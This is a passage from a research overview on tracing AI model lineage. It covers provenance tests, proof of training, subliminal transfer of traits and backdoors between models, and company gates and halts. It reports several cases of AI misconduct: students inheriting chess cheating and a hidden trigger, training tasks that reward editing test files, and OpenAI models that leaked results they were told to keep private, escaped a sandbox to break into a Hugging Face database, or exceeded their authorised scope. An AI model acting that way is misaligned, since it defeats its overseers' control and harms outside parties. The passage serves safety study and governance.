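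Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with shuffling by choosing a quantity that it doesn't affect. In each block of a network they multiply the matrix that leads into the hidden units by the matrix that leads out. In the resulting product $M$, the order of the units cancels out. Training gives these products large diagonal entries in every model of this kind, related or not, so they subtract that shared part and compare what is left:

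$$R=M-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,\qquad M=W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{in}}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the network, $I$ the identity matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ the sum of $M$'s diagonal entries. The subtraction cut the accidental similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The score is symmetric, which seriously limits its use for tracing descent. If models B and C match, B may be the parent of C, C may be the parent of B, or both may come from A. Thakur and Khoury say that determining the direction requires metadata. A dated hash of B from before C existed would at least rule out C as the parent.

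Heavier changes make the comparison harder. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two measures taken directly from the weights dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models, while its own method stayed close to a perfect match. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints researchers had believed robust, and they don't claim that their tool can resist large-scale retraining.

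Two tools make such comparisons with little computation. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes, and returns a result in about two minutes. It can also separate a merge, a model made by averaging the weights of several others, into its parents. For one merge with a published recipe, it recovered each parent's share to within 0.011. The Model Provenance Kit from Cisco, the networking company, first compares the models' architectures and, if that isn't conclusive, compares five features of their weights. It can also search for a model's closest relatives among about 150 base models.

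Both tools are biased towards finding no link. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst possible error, so modelDNA reports a parent only if it estimates the probability at 90% or more. This makes sense in a copyright dispute, but less so for a company that has found a dangerous flaw in a model and wants to find all of its descendants. In that case a false match leads to an unnecessary check, while a missed descendant stays in use. A safety team would probably want a lower threshold than the tools' defaults.

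### Tests that need only a model's outputs

Many of the models that outsiders most want to trace have secret weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test for this case. They send the same random prompts to a suspected child $g$ and a suspected parent $f$, and count how often the two models produce the same next token. For $T$ prompts, the rate of agreement is

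$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big)$$

They then measure how often $g$ agrees with control models that can't be its parents. They report a match only if $g$ agrees with $f$ significantly more often than with any control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Suppose $g$ agrees with its suspected parent on 30% of prompts and with the closest control on 26%. With 300 prompts, that gap is only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be luck. With 3,000 prompts, it is 3.4 standard errors, and the test will probably report a match. But the extra prompts make it just as easy to detect a small similarity that has another cause, such as shared training data. In the experiments, using more prompts identified more of the true parents, but a larger share of the reported matches were wrong. Accuracy also depends on the choice of controls. With only four randomly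 chosen controls, fewer than one in ten reported matches was correct in the more varied of the two benchmarks. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a more distinctive trace. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. The tester checks whether the suspect model gives higher probability to examples that came later in the original model's training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern. The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the main experiments, but it is clear over many examples. The test largely failed to detect three models, with p-values above one in 100,000, but their fine-tuning had also made them much worse at predicting text.

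This test also exposed a false record. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a public model that researchers often use to study training, says that its developers trained it on a version of the data without duplicates. The test strongly suggests that they used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). This was presumably an honest mistake, and signing the documentation would not have corrected it.

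The drawback is that the tester needs the training examples in their original order, which few companies will share. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some of the examples, such as the Wikipedia articles. A company can run the test on its own models without disclosing anything.

| Test | Access needed | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | 210 pairs from 21 models | Found all 69 related pairs |
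| Thakur and Khoury | Weights of both models, with matching architecture | 45 pairs of small language models | Separated all related from all unrelated pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs | No errors |
| Cisco | Downloadable weights | 111 pairs | 4 errors |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to about 3,000 prompts | More than 600 models | 5–10% of reported matches wrong; 10–20% of true ones missed |
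| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers to prompts, plus the original's ordered training data | More than 40 fine-tuned models | p at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases |

The weight tests look better, but their test sets are small and mostly contain models that nobody had tried to disguise, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Cisco's four errors all involved drastically rebuilt models, such as one shrunk from 12 layers to 4.

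### What counts as a derivative?

Some disagreements about lineage are about what the word means. Cisco has published a working definition, the Model Provenance Constitution. Under it, two models are linked if one was trained starting from the other's weights, distilled from the other (trained on its outputs), derived from it by a mechanical step such as compression or merging, or simply copied from it. Models connected by a chain of these steps are also linked. Sharing an architecture, vocabulary, training objective or product family doesn't count. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, for example, are unrelated because neither started from the other's weights. In doubtful cases the default is "independent".

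Zhu and colleagues, like Thakur and Khoury, instead treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher if it starts from fresh random weights, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. This definition fits what their tests can detect. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation, because the student inherits none of its teacher's weights. Cisco's definition therefore includes a kind of descent that its own tool can't reliably find. For controlling successors, Cisco's broader definition is clearly better, because a student can pick up habits from its teacher's outputs.

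Even Cisco's definition is too narrow for models that AI systems help to design. Suppose model A plans model B's training, writes the code and rejects the competing designs, but B starts from random weights and learns from none of A's outputs. Under every definition above, A and B are unrelated. None of these tests is designed to detect A's influence on B, so someone has to record it as it happens.

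### Proving that a training run took place

A record may wrongly list run 188 as the source of B. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a way to test such a claim. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint and notes which data it used since the last one. A verifier later picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training on the stated data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The verifier has to accept small differences, because chips can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next.

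Storage is a large part of the cost. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes (at 14 bytes per parameter), so a thousand checkpoints take up 1.4 petabytes. Repeating 1% of the training run costs about 1% of the original computing bill. The verifier also needs similar hardware and access to the weights and data, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

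A spot check works well against wholesale invention. If a fraction $f$ of the stretches is false, and each false stretch fails when checked, a verifier who repeats $k$ random stretches catches at least one with probability of about

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Twenty checks have an 88% chance of finding the fraud if 10% of the stretches are false, but only a 2% chance if the developer hid something in a single stretch out of a thousand. This is a problem for lineage controls because a short period of undisclosed training may be enough to add an unwanted trait. Researchers have also exploited the allowance for small differences to forge proofs of learning that passed verification.

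*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data" meant to close some of these gaps. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so it can't search for a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also checks each checkpoint for unusually strong memorization of the data it has supposedly just seen. Kuditipudi and colleagues later used the same effect to trace copies. In experiments, the method caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, but the language models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

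A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a model's training without seeing the weights or the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters is ten thousand times as large, and its training takes many thousands of steps, so the method isn't yet practical for frontier models. Replaying selected stretches of training is more realistic for now, but it has to be planned before training starts because, as Thakur and Khoury point out, models that are already public lack the necessary transcripts.

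### A thousand models

Software can write, sign and check a thousand records almost as easily as ten, but a person needs time to read each one. Wang and colleagues needed two hours per model, so a thousand models would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Well-organised records might reduce this to five minutes per model, or 83 hours in total. At that rate, a search that produced a thousand candidates a week would need two full-time reviewers. Five minutes would let them check that a record was complete, but hardly whether the decision behind it was sensible.

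The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of records, because $n$ models make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 499,500 pairs for a thousand models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compares output-based tests on 149 models, and one of its measures covers only false-positive rates of up to 5%, which the paper treats as low. If nearly all of the 499,500 pairs were unrelated, a 5% rate would produce about 25,000 false matches. modelDNA made no errors on 107 unrelated pairs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%, which would still produce about 14,000 false matches.

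Tests with exact p-values can make false matches much rarer. At a threshold of one in a hundred million, the expected number of false matches among all 499,500 pairs is 0.005. False matches therefore need not be an obstacle for a checker with access to the weights. A checker with access only to outputs benefits from a record of each model's declared parent, because comparing each of the thousand models with its declared parent takes a thousand comparisons instead of half a million. When Nikolić and colleagues tested a single named parent in this way, close to 100% of the matches they reported were correct.

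Inside an AI company, the harder problem may be telling close relatives apart. If all thousand candidates come from the same base model, a perfect test will report that every pair is related, without showing whether C came from B or from one of B's siblings. The tests are weakest at making that distinction. When two closely related base models fit almost equally well, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool declares a tie, as it can for models derived from one of two versions of Mistral-7B. Other methods try to reconstruct whole family trees from the distances between models' weights, but they fail on undocumented merges and distillation. A company that stopped keeping records during a busy month of automated research might therefore be unable to work out afterwards which candidates came from which.

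## What can a model inherit that its recorded parentage does not show?

An older model can shape a new one without passing on any weights, and a lineage record that tracks only weights will not show this influence. The older model's outputs can become training data. It can also grade the new model's answers during training, write the code and practice tasks for that training, or propose the ideas behind the new model's design.

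OpenAI has published a harmless example involving rewards and reused outputs. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which outputs with the habit were used in later fine-tuning, which reinforced it. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins.

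Staff could find the goblins by searching for the word. Other traits can pass between models through data that contains nothing to search for.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment went as follows.

1. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
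2. They had the teacher continue thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student was a fresh copy of the same base model, without the owl prompt.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student had picked up the preference for owls. The usual control is another student, trained in the same way on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt.

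The size of the effect varies widely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a preference for wolves on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. With the best settings they found for the model's default system prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed that prompt before asking the questions, the share fell to 12.9%. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with several animals each. Training on a biased teacher's numbers raised the probability of naming the target animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 points for a neutral teacher's numbers.

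Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, an experiment that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes in detail. Teacher and student started from the same random weights, and the teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student then learned to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that didn't stand for any digit, using only synthetic images such as random noise. Although it saw no digits or labels in training, it classified more than half of the test digits correctly, when guessing would get one in ten.

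Their theoretical result explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta_T$ from the shared weights. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own weights move by

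$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the input. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the product can have either sign. The argument covers only a single step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that in the digit experiment the alignment stayed weakly positive throughout training and contributed to what the student learned.

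*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete account for language models. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces, and the student learns the same shift as it is trained to reproduce them. Removing this direction from the teacher while keeping the prompt eliminated nearly all of the effect. Another model represents animals by different directions, so training on the same numbers has much less effect on it.

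### Skills, triggers and cheating

A fondness for owls is a simple trait that a prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests more complicated traits.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% (before training) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
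| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | About 90,000 number lists | 0.0% (male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheats in a chess game it can't win fairly | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% (before training) | 58.3% | Nearly always |

In the chess experiment, control students trained on numbers from unbiased or randomly altered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games. The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The student learned the rule and its trigger from lists that contained neither names nor French.

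These results came from favourable conditions. In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry far more information than the text alone. With text alone, the French rule still transferred, but it took 50 times as much data and peaked at 17.0%. Companies do train on teachers' probabilities, but Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge they haven't established how much this matters in production.

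### How closely related must the models be?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for letter counting. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. These results suggested that a company need only worry about teachers that share the student's base.

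Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this is too simple. They trained students on number lists from biased teachers that were more or less closely related to them, and counted how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
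| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four counts are well above chance. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. So relatedness is a good guide to how strong the effect is in number lists, but an unrelated teacher isn't automatically safe. Two teachers with about the same preference could also pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where it appeared in their own training documents.

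Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (a method known as LoRA). Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that paraphrasing the data often failed to stop the transfer. They did better with "liminal training", which keeps the student close to its base model early in training. On maths problems, it cut the average rise in the trait from 3.32 points to 0.85 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. But Kitkana and Arora report that it failed in the digit experiment.

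### Grades from an older model

A grader gives the student much less information than a teacher does. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, with a prompt about loving cats, picked the best and worst lists, and the researchers trained the student on these choices. Each choice carries a single bit, yet the student's preference for cats rose relative to a control, and it fell when they swapped the labels. In some cases, a second round of grading strengthened the effect.

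Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a standard training method in which a student model learns only from the scores a judge model gives its attempts. The judge's favourite animal measurably influenced the student in 17 of 48 set-ups. The effects were small. A mid-sized one changed the odds between two animal names by about 7%, and the student's actual answers changed in only two set-ups. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourites. They detected no transfer in any set-up where the judge came from a different model family.

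A model used as a judge can also favour models related to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge favours student models trained on data from its relatives. The bias score averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the data, 19.3% when a descendant of the judge had, 8.9% when a model of the same family had, and 2.8% when an unrelated model had. These scores measure bias in evaluation, but developers use evaluation to decide which candidates to keep. A company that uses one model both to write training data and to choose among the resulting candidates will tend to keep those that most resemble that model, even if every grade looks reasonable.

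Newer models may be less biased towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested its models for this bias. Haiku 4.5 rated such transcripts measurably higher, while for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about labels, but a grader could also favour a familiar style with no label attached.

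### Code, training environments and ideas

None of the experiments above varies who wrote the training code, so the case for inheritance through code rests on reasoning about how it would happen. A training environment is a practice task with an automatic scorer. Suppose an older model writes 500 of them, and a program can pass 20 of them by editing the test file. Every model that trains in those 20 may earn rewards for cheating, whatever its base model. The flaw persists until somebody repairs the environments, perhaps long after the company has retired the model that wrote them. A simple controlled test would be to train two copies of one model, one in environments with the flaw and one in environments without it, and compare how often they cheat on new tasks.

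Research ideas vary even more in their effects. The faster matrix multiplication that AlphaEvolve found gives the same answers as the old one, so it should barely affect the behaviour of a model trained with it. But a model's proposal to drop some safety data because the data lowers a benchmark score could change the successor's behaviour a great deal. The record should therefore include what a proposal changed, as well as who or what made it.

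Text on the public web can also influence a model without anyone at the company choosing it. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the checkpoint had trained on published transcripts from that work. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that developers can probably correct narrow, noticeable habits like this with new training data, but that broad attitudes could be hard to change quickly between generations.

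### A record with six contributors

If a model M starts from the weights of a base model B and six other models also contribute to it, its family tree of weights lists only B.

| Model | What it contributed | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Two million worked solutions | Checkpoint, system prompt, filter |
| D2 | Next-token probabilities for web text | The same, and whether it shares B as a base |
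| G1 | Scores during training | Instructions to the grader, share of the total reward |
| G2 | The choice among final checkpoints | The checkpoints it rejected, with their scores |
| C1 | 500 training environments | Version of each, known loopholes |
| C2 | The script that sets the data mix | The proposal behind it, and who accepted it |

A lineage record needs to include the teacher's system prompt. In the owl experiment, the biased teacher and the neutral one have identical weights and differ only in their system prompts, so a signed record would contain the same hashes for both.

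If each contributor had six of its own, M would have 36 lines of influence two generations back and up to 216 three generations back. Many of these would lead to the same models. Suppose a company makes 20 models per generation and picks six contributors for each at random from the generation before. On average, about 18 of the 20 models two generations back would be ancestors of M, and almost certainly all 20 three generations back. The same would be true of every other candidate, so a rule against descendants of one faulty model from three generations back would reject them all.

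The company could ignore distant ancestors if influence reliably faded. In the French experiment, the student showed the behaviour about a quarter as often as its teacher. If each further step kept the same fraction, the rate would fall from 23.5% to about 6% and then 1.4%, but this is a guess. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that work on subliminal learning has covered a single round of distillation, and calls for research on whether traits persist over several. A trait can also become more common, as the goblins did from one release to the next because a reward kept favouring them.

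A record that includes this much is a poor basis for approving or refusing M, but it becomes much more useful once someone finds a fault. If G1 turns out to have rewarded flattery, the company can list every model G1 graded and test those first.

### Testing every model, whatever its ancestors

The alternative is to ignore ancestry and judge each model by its behaviour, and there are good reasons to do this. A dangerous trait is just as dangerous if no ancestor had it, and a record can be false or incomplete. Ancestry is also a weak predictor. When teacher and student had different architectures, 86% of Tang and colleagues' runs failed to beat the controls, so a ban on descendants would mostly reject models that had inherited nothing.

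But a tester has to know what to look for. If the trigger for the French rule appears in one ordinary prompt in a thousand, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts on the student has only about a 21% chance of seeing a French answer. If the record lists a teacher known to have this backdoor, the tester can write 400 prompts with female names and expect about 94 French answers. A tester could also easily miss the wolf preference, which mostly disappeared under a different system prompt.

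However, testers shouldn't check only for the exact fault recorded in the ancestor. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found clusters of related traits that transfer to one another, so a student may pick up a related trait instead of its teacher's own. Yanagisawa and colleagues also saw traits spike and reverse suddenly during training, so a clean result for one checkpoint doesn't show that the next is clean.

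It therefore makes sense to test every model before promotion and use its ancestry to choose additional tests. A fixed set of tests for all candidates would probably not have counted uses of the word "goblin". OpenAI's staff noticed the word in conversations with the model and found the cause by comparing the rewards for answers with and without it. They could do this only because they still had the outputs from training.

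## Who decides inside a company whether a new model goes forward?

At the leading AI companies, senior executives make the final decision on whether a new model goes forward. Staff run the tests, and an internal safety group reviews the results and recommends a decision, which the executives accept or reject. The companies describe these arrangements in published frameworks that they wrote and can change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these frameworks tend to share, including timetables for testing and commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready.

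A company could place a gate at any of four points.

1. Before training. The model doesn't exist yet, so the decision rests on forecasts, on tests of its predecessor, and on how well the company can contain whatever comes out of the run.
2. Before internal deployment. Testers can now examine the model itself, but nobody has seen it do real work.
3. Before the model helps to build later models. By this point staff may have used it for weeks on other tasks, and its mistakes can start to affect its successors. (A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, acts here.)
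4. Before release. The company has the most evidence by now, and the model may already have influenced the next one.

For lineage controls, the gate before building later models matters most. It is also the one that the companies' frameworks treat least clearly.

### The gates at three companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI trains and uses models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI lists no separate stage for using a model to build later ones. That work could fall under research or internal deployment, so a model that drafts an employee's memos and a model that writes its successor's training code may have passed the same review.

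OpenAI's requirements for moving a model forward depend mainly on how it rates the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

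A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group therefore has no veto, but it does have power over the ratings. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI reported that the group had determined that two new models, o3 and o4-mini, fell below High in all three categories. In the November post, OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear how many are made without the group's review.

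Google DeepMind comes closer to having a gate on AI research. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), the company said it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing any model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. It extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the levels for machine-learning research. A governance body within Google judges whether the argument is good enough.

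Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether a new model went forward. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and published safety plans. A risk report assesses whatever models the company has on a given date, rather than each model before it goes forward. If a new model finishes training about every six weeks, it could contribute to a good deal of research before the next report, unless Anthropic assesses it separately.

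### Thresholds for self-improvement

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, for which OpenAI gives two indicators. One is a research agent better than any human scientist. The other is making improvements as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months.

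The speed indicator is a lagging one, as OpenAI itself says. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about three generations of models at that pace before it could say that the condition held. A company could also go from twice as fast to four times as fast without meeting the condition. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of speed, although from a different baseline.

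None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra did, but its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched both models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI calls Astra the first *externally released* model at this level, so an unreleased one may have reached it earlier. OpenAI staff were also using Astra before the public learned of its rating.

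Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the tests behind the rating. The model had to:

- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, from their code and logs;
- write a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip;
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy;
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing;
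- build machine-learning models for past competitions.

These tasks are sensible, but none directly measures the effect on a whole company's researchers, which is what the threshold describes. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with experience from internal use. That experience is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to check.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the only specific requirement for a model rated High for self-improvement is a set of security controls. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale internal deployment. For a model rated High in any category, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response". It describes the High self-improvement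 threshold as an early milestone, by which it should have made progress on the larger investments that a Critical rating would require.

That reasoning makes sense for planning, but the rating doesn't create a check before a model is used for AI research. If a model were very good at research but not at hacking, OpenAI could rate it High and use it to help develop its successor without meeting the internal-deployment requirement for models that are good at hacking. This omission makes little practical difference for GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI also rated it Critical for cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says it expanded monitoring for misalignment and strengthened containment in training.

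A Critical rating should have much larger consequences. The framework says that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has already had to apply the same wording in cybersecurity. It determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI writes the standard and decides when its safeguards meet it, so it also decides when the halt ends. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. Unless that version changes the process, OpenAI would presumably also decide when a halt over self-improvement ends.

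### Halts at OpenAI

OpenAI has stopped work several times since July 2026, which provides some evidence of how these decisions are made in practice. In July it disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model had, among other things, posted its benchmark results publicly after OpenAI told it to keep them private. A day later OpenAI reported that models in a cybersecurity test had left their closed environment and broken into a database belonging to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The public never had access to the versions involved in either case.

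| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
| September | A model in training got limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | Safety and security work |
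| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Work on other models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains OpenAI's August halt of its largest training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting on 19 August. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

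The September halt began with a fault in network settings that should have kept a training environment offline, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By then, OpenAI had been tightening its research environments for weeks. It stopped the affected run, then the other runs on its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that the halt also covered other uses of those models with tools, which OpenAI defined broadly.

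OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, and no regulator ordered the halts. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that under the August restrictions people could not proceed with a workload until it met the requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The public can't tell from the halts whether the advisory group ever wanted a longer one.

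These cases show that a company in a race will sometimes stop expensive work, which sceptics of voluntary frameworks had reason to doubt. But both training halts followed incidents, so they worked more as emergency responses than as checks before work could proceed. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision was closer to such a check, because tests led OpenAI to hold the model back before any customer had it. Reuters carried the news in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), and OpenAI has since cited the model as one it held back to meet its safety standards.

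A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build later models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The names suggest a close relationship, but they don't show whether the later model started from the earlier one's weights, learned from its outputs, or used its code. It would be useful to know whether it did and, if so, what OpenAI did about the fault in the earlier model.

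OpenAI has also built ways to stop smaller pieces of work quickly. Under the August rules, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system flagging a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI has since added a "control room" that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. In the worst case, stopping the activity would take about an hour, almost all of it before anyone gives the order. Pausing when staff are unsure is still a good default, since at most promotion decisions an unsure reviewer faces pressure to let the model go forward.

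### Safety cases

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, with safety cases as the goal. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, in which a developer states a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

For a training run, the main claim might be that the model won't affect any computer outside the research cluster. Three arguments could support it: the model can't reach the outside network, monitors would catch an attempt in time to stop it, and earlier checkpoints rarely made such attempts. Each depends on assumptions that the developer writes down beforehand. If an assumption turns out to be false, as the one about network settings did in September, reviewers can see which part of the case has failed, which a list of test scores wouldn't make clear,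 and ask whether the rest is strong enough.

The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation, since each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. By November, it said it had introduced them. The next question is whether a weak safety case has ever kept a training run from starting, because safety cases don't restrain a company that always finds its own arguments convincing.

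### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for more capable models. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

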